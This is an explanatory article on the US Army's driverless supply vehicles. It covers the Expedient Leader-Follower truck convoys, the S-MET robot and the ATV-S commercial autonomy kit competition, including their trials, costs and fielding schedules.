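# US Army autonomous ground logistics: Leader-Follower truck convoys and the S-MET robot

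## Why the Army wanted driverless supply vehicles, and how such vehicles are controlled

Driverless supply vehicles are trucks and small cargo carriers that move an army's fuel, water, ammunition and baggage with nobody at the wheel. The US Army has pursued them since 2017 through three programs. Expedient Leader-Follower (ExLF), which ran until 2023, put driving kits on heavy cargo trucks so they could follow a vehicle driven by a human. Under its successor, the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S), the Army turned to commercial kits for the same trucks. The Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport (S-MET) is a remote-controlled robot that carries an infantry unit's equipment. The Army started the truck programs in response to losses on supply convoys in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the robot program to reduce the weight infantry soldiers carry.

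### Convoys and heavy packs

For years, supply convoys in Iraq and Afghanistan used roads where insurgents could plant bombs. *Sustain the Mission Project* (Eady, Siegel and colleagues, 2009), a study for the Army Environmental Policy Institute, gives yearly casualty figures from the Center for Army Lessons Learned. They add up to 3,046 soldiers and civilians, including contractors, killed or wounded on resupply convoys between fiscal years 2003 and 2007. Iraq accounted for 2,858, with a peak of 994 in 2004. In Afghanistan, the number rose every year, from 5 to 75. Resupply casualties made up about 10 to 12 percent of all Army casualties. The figures do not separate bomb casualties from gunfire casualties.

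The same study gives a rate of one casualty for every 24 fuel convoys in Afghanistan in fiscal 2007. This rate is less certain than the casualty count because it rests on two estimates. The Army kept no tally of convoys, so Eady and colleagues divided the fuel sold in the theater by the capacity of a notional 16-truck convoy. They also attributed half of all resupply casualties to fuel because fuel was about half of what convoys carried. In *Army Sees Smart Energy as Mission Critical* (2013), Katherine Hammack, then the assistant secretary responsible for Army energy, gave a lower figure, saying that one in every 46 convoys in Afghanistan suffered a casualty. She estimated that 20 percent of casualties there occurred during resupply. Because the study's rate is casualties per fuel convoy and Hammack's is the share of all convoys with any casualty, comparing them can't show whether the roads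 had become safer.

Bell argued in *Automated Convoy Operations*, a briefing for the Army's transportation branch, that the Army could not add more armor to its trucks without giving up payload and mobility. Truck units were also losing hauling capacity because they had to crew their own escort vehicles. Bell proposed leader-follower kits partly to free drivers for that escort work.

The Army was short of transport as well as worried about its drivers. In *Application of Expedient Leader-Follower Technology to an Infantry Brigade Combat Team*, Bobzin, Leichty and Winkler (2019) estimated that an infantry brigade combat team can move 58 percent of its own people and equipment in one lift. They saw no prospect of closing the gap by adding soldiers under existing budgets and personnel caps. A kit that still needs a watchful soldier in every cab eases this shortage much less than one that lets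 trucks run with no one in the cab.

Infantry soldiers on foot often carry 60 to 120 pounds each, according to Captain Erika Hanson, who helped manage the S-MET program (Lopez, 2018, *New SMET will take the load off Infantry Soldiers*). For a squad of nine, that is 540 to 1,080 pounds. A machine that carries this load only has to keep up with people walking, whereas a cargo truck has to stay on the road at convoy speed. Someone is also nearly always close enough to steer the machine.

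### How much the machine decides

Bobzin and colleagues define autonomy as technology that lets robots carry out functions that people traditionally performed, and warn that attempts to rank it on a single scale have mostly caused confusion. A rough ranking is still useful for supply vehicles, though real systems mix control modes.

In **teleoperation**, a person drives the vehicle by radio and makes every steering and speed decision. The vehicle needs a receiver and motors to work its controls, plus cameras if the driver can't see it. The simplest controller is a thumb joystick held by a soldier walking nearby, like S-MET's.

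Driving from a screen is much harder. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on remote driving over rough ground, describes the operator's picture as incomplete and delayed. Jorge Rivero, a former Marine bomb-disposal technician, writes in Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* that in Afghanistan in 2013 he spent nearly forty minutes edging a robot down a shallow ravine. He stopped every few meters to switch between four cameras, none of which clearly showed what the tracks were about to hit.

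If the link fails, a teleoperated vehicle either stops or keeps moving out of control, as the Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash explained in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*. Lost contact was the most common cause of mission failure for Rivero's team, and it happened most often behind buildings and in ditches. A fiber-optic cable defeats jamming, but according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), it limits the vehicle's range, and shrapnel or rough ground can cut it. According to the same commentary, remote driving protects operators without greatly reducing the number of people an army needs.

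Teleoperation is still useful in its own right. Most ground robots in Ukraine were still under remote control in spring 2026, and by August they were completing more than 25,000 missions a month, including supply runs, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*.

In a **leader-follower** convoy, a person drives the first vehicle, and the trucks behind steer, accelerate and brake themselves along its path. The driver picks the road and judges whether the convoy can get through. Each follower must track its position relative to the leader's path, keep its distance, and react to anything that has moved into the way since the leader passed.

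It does not need to see the truck in front to do this. Breaking Defense's *Army Wants 70 Self-Driving Supply Trucks By 2020* describes the method used by Robotic Research, which developed the ExLF driving software. Cameras, radars and lasers on the lead truck pick out fixed objects such as telephone poles, rocks and bits of curb, and the truck radios their positions to the followers. If the leader passed 1.9 meters to the left of a pole and a follower measures 1.8 meters, the follower has drifted 10 centimeters to the right and corrects its course.

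Between landmarks, it relies on inertial navigation, a form of dead reckoning that uses gyroscopes and accelerometers. The average error is about 10 centimeters after 100 meters. The company's president, Alberto Lacaze, thought one landmark a mile would be enough in most areas. If the error grew in proportion to distance, a truck would be about 1.6 meters off its line after a mile, which is tolerable on an open desert track but dangerous on a narrow bridge.

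A follower that loses its radio link still has the stretch of path it has already received, and could in principle drive to the end of it, but nobody in the lead vehicle could send it an ambush warning or a command to stop. Halting is the cautious choice, but Shawn McKay, who led the study behind RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020), pointed out that one stalled truck leaves the whole convoy vulnerable.

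McKay's team also estimated what different arrangements would gain:

| Convoy arrangement | Reduction in soldiers at risk |
|---|---|
| One soldier in each follower's driver's seat, watching the system | 28 percent |
| Crewed lead truck, empty followers | 37 percent |
| No one in any vehicle | 78 percent |

Removing the lone monitor from each follower truck improves the result by only nine points. The team recommended starting with monitors in the cabs, an arrangement it judged ready at the time for highways and city roads.

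In **waypoint navigation**, a person sets a list of points on a map, and the vehicle drives from one to the next without a leader. It has to work out its own position and find a way around obstacles, with no human driver ahead to show that the ground is passable. An Army waypoint-following demonstrator, a 9.6-ton six-wheeler, could move at up to 50 miles an hour while avoiding obstacles, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Making Unmanned Ground Vehicles Operate More Autonomously*.

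Following a stored route differs little from leader-follower. Lacaze said his company had shown on earlier programs that a truck could follow a path a leader had recorded a month before. Ukrainian troops now use a similar method. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a ground robot covered almost 20 kilometers of a previously scanned route with nobody steering, while its crew watched for mines and drones. Because the route is stored on board, such a vehicle can keep driving if its communications link breaks, but people can't then change the route when conditions change.

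**Driving without a set route.** The person names a destination or a task, and the machine chooses the way. Besides doing everything described above, it must compare possible routes, judge which ground will bear its weight, and detect when it is lost. *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), a National Research Council study done for the Army by a committee of outside experts, estimated that such a vehicle would need little or no human control and therefore little radio communication, whereas teleoperation needs a strong link at all times and following needs a moderate one. Losing the link therefore disrupts the driving least in this mode, though nobody can then call the vehicle back.

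### Why a supply track is harder than a city street

Robotaxis already navigate cities on their own, but those streets have traffic laws and fairly consistent markings. McKay objected in 2020 that developers had tested automated driving mainly in such well-kept surroundings. A military truck may have to drive where there are no lane markings, signs or pavement, and the truck ahead may disappear in the dust it raises.

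A sensor system tuned for caution treats tall grass, a low branch or a dust cloud as a solid obstacle and brakes, where a human driver would go straight through. A system tuned to brake less often may miss a rock in the grass. In 2002 the National Research Council listed telling which plants a vehicle can push through, and detecting water and mud, among the abilities that autonomous off-road driving still lacked.

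Researchers are still working on how driverless vehicles can handle vegetation. *When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a small robot, built on the chassis of a radio-controlled model truck, that drove about two kilometers through bushes and dense grass. The robot requested a map from a drone overhead when its software's measure of its own uncertainty rose above 0.75. Vegetation pushed the measure past that level, and the drone's map brought it down to 0.19. A convoy that depends on this method needs a drone in the air and a link to it.

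Satellite navigation is also unreliable in war. Canyon walls block the signal and an enemy can jam it, so the Robotic Research system treats GPS as one input among several. Jamming can also cut the control link. According to one unit interviewed in CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline*, the Starlink terminals that Ukrainian crews use to steer robots need GPS to locate themselves and connect, and heavy jamming can cut them off completely. Even when the link works, an enemy with direction-finding equipment can trace the transmissions, so a convoy that constantly exchanges video and position data is easier to find. Vehicles that can drive for long stretches without transmitting therefore have an advantage.

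Pedestrians also pose a harder problem for a military truck than for a robotaxi, which can safely stop for anyone in the road on the assumption that they mean no harm. If a driverless supply truck did the same, anyone willing to stand in front of it could halt a load of fuel and perhaps every vehicle behind it, but a truck that didn't stop would sooner or later run over a civilian. Human drivers decide what to do by judging the situation. They also notice loose trash, trodden grass or freshly dug earth that may indicate a bomb, and Lacaze expected people to stay better than his software at this for the foreseeable future.

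### Forerunners before 2017

The Army was working on follower vehicles well before ExLF. Around 2000, its vehicle research center in Michigan began the Robotic Follower demonstration, whose intended loads included rucksacks and supplies. According to the National Research Council, the Army planned to show in fiscal 2006 that a follower could drive off-road up to 24 hours behind its leader.

Future Combat Systems, the Army's large modernization program of that decade, included a one-ton robot called the Mule for transport and reconnaissance. The Army wanted unmanned vehicles in service as early as 2010, but the Council doubted that the technology would be ready that soon. The Defense Department cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009, and the Army gave up the Mule soon afterwards.

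Smaller efforts got further. Lacaze said that Robotic Research and General Dynamics had sent fully autonomous road-clearing vehicles to Afghanistan in 2008, under an urgent special-operations program that skipped the usual testing. He could give no details, and road clearing is slow work on an existing road. The Army moved to add-on kits for cargo trucks. In 2014, Lockheed Martin and the Michigan center used the Autonomous Mobility Appliqué System to run trucks without drivers at Fort Hood, Texas. Autonomous Ground Resupply, the research effort that led to ExLF, developed the kits further toward a working convoy. Its goal, according to the U.S. Army's *The Future is now at JRTC*, was to have three soldiers in an armored vehicle lead nine loaded trucks.

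### From prototype to fielding

After a demonstration, the Army is still a long way from having a usable fleet. It normally writes and approves a formal requirement, then pays for development and testing, then decides on production. It then fields the equipment, which means issuing it to units for regular use. A program that has cleared the early steps and has its own place in the budget is called a "program of record".

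A directed requirement lets Army leaders order a limited capability for soldiers quickly, ahead of the full requirements process, and signing one releases funding. The Army Force Management School's *Capabilities Development Systems Acquisition Mgmt Primer* (2013) groups it with the procedures for urgent wartime needs. Under a 2018 policy, the Army accepts a directed requirement as the basis for a rapid prototyping project (U.S. Army, 2018). The directed requirement for ExLF, dated May 4, 2017, funded the design and construction of prototypes but did not commit the Army to buying a fleet.

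Soldiers then try the prototypes before the Army settles the final requirement. The 2018 S-MET plan, for example, called for holding a contest among ten vehicles, narrowing them to four, having infantry units use those for a year, choosing one winner, making a small first production run, and then fielding the vehicle.

The usual contract for such prototypes is an other transaction agreement, which is exempt from some federal purchasing laws. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency first received the power to sign them in 1989, according to MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026). Congress made the Pentagon's authority to use them for prototypes permanent in 2015. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says their appeal is that they can attract commercial technology firms that don't usually work for the military. In April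 2025 the president ordered the Pentagon to prefer them.

If a prototype meets the criteria in its agreement, the Pentagon can give the same company a production contract without a new competition. In fiscal 2024 it committed more than $16 billion to prototype agreements, but GAO found that the Pentagon did not know how many of them had led to production, because it does not systematically track the standard contracts that follow.

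## Expedient Leader-Follower: trucks that follow one driven vehicle, 2017 to 2023

### A 36-month deadline

In 2017 the team promoting leader-follower trucks presented a seven-year plan to the Army. According to Bobzin and colleagues, the Army Chief of Staff rejected it and told the team to get something "good enough, fast enough, cheap enough" to soldiers within 36 months. The team proposed using the add-on kits the Army was already developing under Autonomous Ground Resupply, and Army leaders signed the directed requirement on May 4, 2017.

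The truck was the Palletized Load System (PLS), a heavy Oshkosh vehicle that carries eight pallets and can tow a trailer with eight more. In a May 2017 budget document, the U.S. Army planned for up to seven followers behind each crewed leader, beginning with three. It later raised the goal to nine. The Army originally planned to put 300 self-driving trucks into service in 2025, according to Axios' *The Army steps up its pace on self-driving cars* (2019), but Army Secretary Mark Esper asked for a faster schedule in 2018 after a demonstration impressed him.

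Four contractors divided the work, as Lacaze (2017) showed in slides for an industry conference. Robotic Research supplied the autonomy kit under a three-year, $49.7 million contract from 2018. Oshkosh supplied the by-wire kit, which controls the steering, throttle and brakes electronically. DCS built the radio link and the screen a soldier in the lead vehicle uses to set up and monitor the followers. Lockheed Martin integrated the parts and checked them against the requirements. The kits connected through standard interfaces, so the Army could in principle move the autonomy kit to any vehicle with a compatible by-wire kit.

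The Army also wanted software that it owned. Its Robotic Technology Kernel is a library of driving modules for many kinds of ground robot. Ernat (2018), in *Building a foundation for MUMT*, gave the Army's reasons for such a library: firms could compete to replace a single module, no supplier could lock the Army in, and testers could limit their checks to what had changed.

For most of the ExLF program, though, the kernel had no adequate convoy software. *Autonomous Convoy Operations in the Robotic Technology Kernel (RTK)* (Alton, Bries and Hernandez, 2020) proposed two methods for adding it. One used a cheap downward-facing camera to locate a vehicle, and the other matched a hand-drawn route map to what the vehicle's sensors detected. *New Autonomous Technologies at Camp Grayling Greatly Reduce Risks* (Thomas, 2021) reported that Army engineers were still working in July 2021 to bring the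 convoy functions from Autonomous Ground Resupply into the kernel. They had done so by January 2022, less than 18 months before the program closed.

### How a follower truck drives

Major Benjamin Hormann, the Army's project officer for ExLF, told Army Times that the leader passes on its path by dropping electronic "breadcrumbs", which the followers pick up in turn. The leader also sends the landmark positions described earlier. GPS World's *Developing systems to automate moving groups of trucks* says the trucks also build and share three-dimensional maps of their surroundings using lidar, which measures distance by laser.

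Each follower then works out where it is relative to that path. Besides landmarks and inertial navigation, Lacaze's 2017 design included radios that measure the distance between trucks. Robotic Research's *Autonomy* explains that the company's software combines such measurements by treating each one as a spring joining two positions, stiff if the measurement is reliable and soft if it is doubtful. The software then looks for the arrangement of vehicles that puts the least total strain on the springs.

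Suppose the radio measures the distance to the truck ahead as 100 meters, with a typical error of 10 centimeters, while dead reckoning gives 101 meters, with a typical error of one meter. If the software weights each measurement by the inverse square of its error, the radio measurement counts a hundred times as much and the combined estimate is 100.01 meters. When an enemy jams GPS, the software loses that measurement and relies on the others. A follower that can't find an expected landmark continues to the next one. If its position data become too poor, it can track the truck in front.

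The software then steers, brakes and accelerates through the by-wire kit. Sideways error matters more than the size of the gap between trucks. The Army wants its trucks hundreds of meters apart to survive an attack. Lacaze wanted every follower to stay within one tire width of the leader's tracks, which is vital if engineers have cleared mines only from that strip.

The Army has published no measurement of how close ExLF came to this. A different system, described in *GPS-Independent Autonomous Vehicle Convoying with UWB Ranging and Vehicle Models* (Thompson, Jones and colleagues, 2022), repeated a leader's path to within one to five meters at following distances of 10 to 50 meters. That system relied on ranging radios and models of the vehicle's motion, so its accuracy is a poor guide to what ExLF could do with more sensors, but it does suggest that a tire's width is a demanding target.

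The follower must also detect hazards the leader never encountered. Radar works through dust, smoke and rain, while lidar detects the ground surface and objects precisely, according to Oshkosh's *Using autonomous technology to protect our soldiers*. Holes are difficult to detect at speed. Lacaze responded to this problem in 2017 by noting that the convoy had a human leader, but that only helps with holes that are already there when the leader passes. With gaps of 300 meters at 30 miles an hour, the ninth follower reaches a given spot more than three minutes after the leader.

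The by-wire kit could brake automatically to make a collision less severe, and a soldier could take control of a follower, drive it around an obstacle and return it to the route. In January 2022, Robotic Research was still working on "safe harbor" functions, which determine what a truck does under attack or when its sensors fail, according to *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology* (Tadjdeh, 2022). Public sources don't give the rules for stopping, including how long a follower would drive without a radio link, what size of obstacle would stop it, or whether one halted truck would halt all those behind it.

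### How many soldiers it saves

An Army truck normally carries two soldiers, a driver and a truck commander. Nine cargo trucks need 18 soldiers, and an armored lead vehicle with a driver, commander and gunner brings the total to 21. If the nine trucks drive themselves with empty cabs, the convoy needs only the three soldiers in the lead vehicle.

In 2021, however, the equipment allowed only four followers per leader, according to a U.S. Army article on the Fort Polk trial co-written by the commander of the company using the equipment. A squad of ten trucks had to split into two groups, each with its own two-person lead truck. The table shows the totals for both arrangements, with and without a soldier in each follower as a safety rider.

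| Convoy | All trucks fully crewed | One rider per follower | Empty followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: armored lead vehicle and nine followers | 21 | 12 | 3 |
| 2021 equipment: two lead trucks, each with four followers | 20 | 12 | 4 |

In both cases the riders halve the saving. But if the lead truck breaks down or an enemy disables it, a soldier in the next truck can authorize that truck to take over, which is harder to arrange if the next cab is empty. Riders can also watch for ambushes and shoot back.

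Bobzin and colleagues point out that a ten-truck convoy with conventional crews has at least 20 soldiers to defend it in an ambush, whereas one with fully automated followers has only two, each in much greater danger. Those two would also have to load and prepare all ten trucks unless other soldiers helped.

The Army's answer was to keep the drivers and either assign them to escort vehicles or rest them for the next run. It said it was not developing the technology to shrink truck companies. But drivers in escort vehicles are still on the road. Two more three-person escort vehicles would raise the number of soldiers in the nine-follower convoy from three to nine.

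### A brigade's supply in simulation

Bobzin and colleagues, three officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, tested whether ExLF would help an infantry brigade supply itself in major combat. In their 2019 simulation, a support battalion with 28 cargo trucks and five fuel trucks had to supply six other battalions for 21 days, each of which could hold three days' worth of water, fuel, ammunition and other goods. Daily consumption varied randomly around Army planning figures. An optimization program assigned the available trucks, giving priority to the units shortest of supplies, the most essential goods and the infantry.

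They represented ExLF by increasing the number of available trucks by half. They reasoned that drivers must rest eight hours a day, which limits a crewed truck to 16 hours of work, while a truck that needs no driver could run for 24.

They counted each time a battalion ended a day with less than two days' worth of any type of supply:

| Simulated brigade | Shortfalls in 21 days |
|---|---|
| Without ExLF | 37 |
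| With ExLF | 4 |

The four remaining shortfalls were tiny, and the worst still left 1.975 days of supply. Fuel supply improved most, but five fuel trucks still could not meet all of the demand. No battalion ran out of any supplies even without ExLF, and Bobzin and colleagues concluded that the results did not clearly show a need for the technology.

The simulation provides little evidence about whether ExLF would work, because the officers assumed that followers could do everything crewed trucks could. It left out enemy action and the extra time that a smaller crew needs for loading. It allowed for ordinary maintenance, with 85 percent of trucks available on average, but not for breakdowns of the kits or the extra wear of running day and night. Availability would have to fall to about 57 percent to cancel the whole 50 percent gain, though a smaller drop would bring back some of the shortfalls.

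Safety riders would reduce the saving in exposed soldiers more than they would affect this result. A convoy with two soldiers in the leader and one rider in each of four followers needs 144 soldier-hours a day to run around the clock. The ten soldiers normally assigned to five trucks can supply 160 if each rests for eight hours. So the trucks could still run continuously, but only 16 soldier-hours a day would be left for loading and maintenance.

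### Trials at Fort Polk and Camp Grayling

Engineers tried out new functions at Camp Grayling, a training area in Michigan. In October 2017, two American trucks followed a British one there, with two robotic Humvees as escorts, according to National Defense's *Army Rolling Ahead With Manned-Unmanned Convoys* (2018). British and American teams returned for another convoy demonstration in 2019, described in the U.S. Army's *US UK coordinate autonomous last mile resupply*. By summer 2021, the engineers were running what they called "shake-out" tests at the camp to find faults in new ExLF software before soldiers received it.

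The Army held the main soldier trial at Fort Polk, Louisiana, with the 41st Transportation Company. It had planned to start the yearlong trial in the summer of 2019 but began it in September 2020. Soldiers of the 41st were already trying convoy techniques with the trucks by March 2020, so the Army still got prototypes to soldiers within 36 months of the directed requirement.

Published counts of the trucks differ because the plan changed and because some counts include test vehicles. Ernat gave 70 on one slide and 60 on another. Breaking Defense reported in 2018 that the larger number consisted of 10 trucks for safety tests and 60 for soldiers. The Army first planned to split the 60 equally between the 41st and the 15th Transportation Company at Fort Sill, Oklahoma. By April 2021 the 41st had all 60, according to *Leader–Follower vehicles to offer Army increased operational capability* (Wakefield,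 2021). That fall Hormann put the total at 80 equipped trucks, 60 of them at Fort Polk. Public accounts do not explain the ten trucks beyond the earlier total of 70.

The original plan also called for 30 robotic trucks to operate beside 30 ordinary ones as a control group. After the Army fitted kits to every truck in the 41st, the company had no unmodified trucks for that comparison, although soldiers could still drive the equipped ones by hand. The Army has not published a comparison of robotic and manual operation.

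Each month the company went on a training mission of three to five days and reported back to the developers. When soldiers asked for grid lines on the camera view they used for remote driving, the developers added them within 90 days. A more serious problem was that, until late 2020, a robotic convoy could not back out of danger. Robotic Research (2020) itself called this potentially life-threatening when it demonstrated a reversing function on three trucks with trailers. In January 2022 the Army still planned to make the system more reliable and rugged, and a Robotic Research executive said the sensors needed hardening, though he argued that the technology was ready to deploy.

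By fall 2021 the trucks at Fort Polk had covered at least 2,000 "unmanned" miles, according to Army Times. Soldiers rode along, so "unmanned" here means that the software was driving. The distance is small, about 33 miles per truck if the Army counted each truck's miles separately, or 133 if it counted the miles of each four-follower convoy only once. At Project Convergence, an Army technology exercise in Arizona that fall, robotic vehicles covered more than 3,000 additional miles, but the vehicles included an all-terrain vehicle and a Marine Corps truck as well as the PLS.

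The Army also planned to use ten of the trucks in a combat exercise at Fort Polk's Joint Readiness Training Center in late summer or early fall 2021. They were to supply the visiting unit in convoys of one leader and four followers. The exercise would have been a much better test than a rehearsed demonstration, but the public record does not include the result. In January 2022 Hormann said that the 41st would take part in three training-center exercises over the next two years.

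The article on the Fort Polk trial says the trucks could drive on any surface and in any conditions as if they had full crews, but it offers no data to support this. The Army never published how often soldiers had to take over, how often followers stopped for no good reason, how many collisions or lost links occurred, how far the kits ran between failures, or what share of them worked on a typical day. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the trucks were nearly ready for war or only for supervised training.

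Safety approval was a separate obstacle. In 2017 Lacaze predicted that getting approval to run trucks with nobody aboard would be the biggest challenge. He later told GPS World that government testers wanted hundreds of thousands of miles of driving after changes to the autonomy system. The developers were updating the software every 90 days, so even 100,000 miles per update would have meant almost 1,700 miles for each of the 60 trucks every three months, far more than they seem to have driven in the entire trial up to 2021.

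### The closure in 2023

As late as August 2021, the Army expected to have six PLS companies in fiscal 2023 and to equip all their trucks for leader-follower driving. It planned to offer the kit on other new trucks from 2027 and to reach nine followers per leader in the 2030s.

Instead, the Army closed the program in 2023. Breaking Defense reported that year that the Army had given Oshkosh and Robotic Research contracts to wind down the work and return the trucks to their non-robotic form. The Army would not say how many trucks this involved. Robotic Research put its award at $53.1 million but said the money covered the "last 60-month sprint", so it probably paid for five years of work and not just for removing the kits. Oshkosh did not disclose its share.

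The Army did not say publicly that ExLF had failed. Its explanation was that it would look for commercial driving kits through a new competition instead of paying to develop its own. This change may have been a sensible response to private investment in self-driving vehicles, but it also meant that the Army never had to announce whether its own system had met the standard for production.

The convoy functions remained in the government's software library after the program ended, and the Army had already used the same kit in its robotic combat vehicle program. Robotic Research wanted a place in the new competition. It said the government could add its own software modules to AutoDrive, the system whose military version had driven the ExLF trucks.

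## Autonomous Transport Vehicle System: commercial driving kits for the same trucks, 2023 to 2026

### What the Army asked firms to supply

After closing ExLF, the Army sought driving kits that companies had already largely developed. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, ran the search as a competition called the Ground Expeditionary Autonomy Retrofit System, or GEARS. It opened in May 2023 and gave companies until June 13 to respond. Breaking Defense reported that any selected firm had to be able to convert up to six trucks within 12 months of its contract and 50 or more within 30 months. Kurt Bruck of Neya Systems, one of the selected firms, said in C4ISRNET's *Gears of war* (2023) that the aim was to field autonomy and not to develop "something new and novel".

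The Army still built on its earlier work. According to DefenseScoop's *DIU issues solicitation for GEARS program to convert older vehicles* (2023), the government offered competitors trucks, navigation software, safety computers, simulation tools and control screens. The new kits also needed a PLS that already had by-wire controls. The Army mainly wanted industry to provide the sensors and software that do the driving, which Robotic Research had supplied for ExLF.

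The solicitation called for three driving modes: convoy operations, waypoint navigation and teleoperation. It also specified an open architecture, meaning published interfaces that would let the Army add sensors or software from other suppliers later. Waypoint navigation, which needs no human leader, was the most ambitious item.

The Army wanted this because of the kind of war it now expected. In the C4ISRNET article, Phil Cotter of Robotic Research described the convoys of the previous 20 years, which had 15 or 20 vehicles and an escort, as large, slow targets. He argued that trucks would have to spread out against an enemy with long-range precision weapons. Leader-follower driving frees the most soldiers from driving when many trucks follow one leader, the formation Cotter wanted to avoid. Trucks that navigate by waypoints can travel alone or in pairs without a driver for each small group.

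A 2023 Army briefing, NDIA's *PM Force Projection*, describes a convoy function with up to four followers behind each leader, adjustable gaps and a manual mode. The ExLF equipment was also limited to four followers in 2021. The briefing presents full autonomy as a long-term goal that the Army would approach in steps.

### From 51 contenders to one

A panel of Army leaders and technical experts chose three companies from 51 contenders, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Autonomous Navigation Kits*. They were Carnegie Robotics, Neya Systems and Robotic Research, which soon renamed itself Forterra. The Army announced their agreements in December 2023. Higgins (2023), in *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System*, set out the plan:

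| Phase | Companies | Prototypes per company | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | Demonstrations in fiscal 2024 |
| 2 | Up to 2 | 6 | Formal Army testing |
| 3 | 1 | 41 | Equipping a first unit |

The first phase cost $14.8 million for 12 prototypes, or about $1.2 million each. This figure is a poor estimate of a production kit's price because it also covered engineering and support for the demonstrations. The later phases were options that the Army could decline. For example, Neya's agreement had a ceiling of $22.1 million, of which the Army committed $6.3 million, according to *Army Award*, a Federal Compass contract database entry.

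During phase 1, the companies' trucks were to undergo operational, safety and cybersecurity evaluations. In a February 2024 briefing, the Army expected this work to end between October and December 2024. The Army dropped Neya that fall and kept Carnegie and Forterra. The choice became public only on February 25, 2025, when officials mentioned it at an industry conference, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping*. No public account explains why the Army dropped Neya.

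For the second phase, officials said they planned to take some form of the trucks to the Project Convergence exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in March 2025 and begin formal testing that summer. Soldiers of the 3rd Infantry Division at Fort Stewart, Georgia, would also try them. The Army has released no results from any of these three planned events.

By early May 2026 the Army had picked Carnegie Robotics over Forterra, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. The Army office in charge of the program attributed the choice to what Carnegie's system had demonstrated. It did not publish test scores, so outsiders can't tell how wide Carnegie's margin was or how often a soldier had to take over either company's trucks. Forterra, which had the most experience with the Army's robotic trucks, lost the contract to replace its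 own system.

The Army moved to production quickly. On May 18 it announced that it intended to award a single ten-year production contract, according to MySetAside's *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026). SamSearch's *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026) reports that on June 3 the Army asked Carnegie alone for a proposal, due nine days later. The contract would set the terms first, and the Army would order kits later in whatever numbers it could afford. In the request, the Army lists the same three driving modes as in the 2023 solicitation and classes the purchase as "non-commercial". That label suggests that the kit has become a military product, even though the Army set out to buy from the commercial market. The Army does not appear to have announced an award since.

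### When the trucks will reach soldiers

Three reports give different dates for the first trucks. Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Begin Fielding First Autonomous Logistics Trucks In FY ‘27* dates from early 2025, soon after the cut to two vendors. Defense Daily's *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer* came later. It quotes Colonel Ken Bernier as project manager for autonomous robotic capabilities, a title he did not yet have in the U.S. Army's *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* in August 2025. It also treats the final choice of vendor as still to come, so the report of Carnegie's victory is the newest and gives the current date for the first trucks.

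| Date of report | Choice of one vendor | First trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Expected April to June 2026 | Fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027) |
| Between August 2025 and spring 2026 | Expected summer 2026 | Early fiscal 2028 (late 2027) |
| Spring 2026, by May 4 | Carnegie chosen | By mid-fiscal 2027 (about March 2027) |

The newest date is more than six months earlier than the previous one, and officials have not publicly explained why. It is still later than the Army first hoped. In February 2025 Major General Michelle Donahue, who led the Army's Combined Arms Support Command, expected fielding in 12 to 18 months, which would have meant August 2026 at the latest.

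She warned then that a stopgap budget could stretch this to 24 months. Congress had not passed a defense spending bill for fiscal 2025, so the Pentagon was operating under a continuing resolution, a temporary law that held spending at the previous year's level. Roaten reported in *Budget delays to impact US Army Autonomous Transport Vehicle system fielding* that Donahue was concerned that without money for the tests, the Army couldn't choose a winner and so couldn't begin final testing. It is unclear how much the stopgap delayed the program, but the Army chose its vendor about when it had planned to.

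Buying commercial kits has not been noticeably faster than developing a kit. If the first unit gets its trucks in March 2027, almost four years will have passed since the GEARS solicitation. ExLF took about as long to go from its directed requirement to a company with all 60 of its trucks, and the first ATV-S unit is due to receive only 41.

Those 41 trucks are prototypes, although officials and headlines often call their delivery "fielding". The Army must complete the final testing and "full materiel release" that Donahue mentioned before it can issue the kits for regular use. Materiel release is the Army's formal finding that equipment is safe, works as intended and has the spare parts and training to support it. The Army has published no date for it. The Army also needs money for the kits. HigherGov's *Robotics and Applique Systems* lists a fiscal 2026 request of only about $0.5 million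 in the procurement line that ATV-S shares with S-MET, and the ATV-S part of that was for running the program. The Army also needs more trucks that can accept a kit, and wants new PLS A2 trucks built with the necessary wiring and computers.

### Could a truck company deliver half as much again?

Donahue also said she expected the kits to let truck companies in Army divisions raise their sustained throughput, the amount they can deliver day after day, by 50 percent while moving continuously over "varied and unpredictable routes". Neither Roaten nor Breaking Defense reports a trial or calculation behind the figure.

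Donahue's 50 percent figure most likely assumes that trucks would no longer have to stop while drivers sleep. According to the GEARS solicitation, quoted in Popular Science's *The Pentagon wants to retrofit vehicles to drive themselves* (2023), drivers' "work-to-rest cycles" limit how long supplies can keep moving, and Higgins lists removing those cycles among the characteristics the Army wants. Bobzin and colleagues assumed the same 50 percent gain in their simulation because trucks without drivers could run for 24 hours a day instead of 16. Donahue did not say whether her figure had the same origin.

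A real company would gain the full 50 percent only if driver rest were its only limit. Suppose a round trip takes four hours, including loading and unloading. A crewed truck makes four trips in its 16 hours, and a driverless one makes six in 24. If the driverless truck needs an extra hour per trip, because it drives more cautiously or because fewer soldiers are there to load it, it makes 4.8 trips and the gain falls to 20 percent. With two extra hours per trip, the gain disappears. Depots would also have to load trucks all night, and any safety riders the Army kept would have fewer hours left to help.

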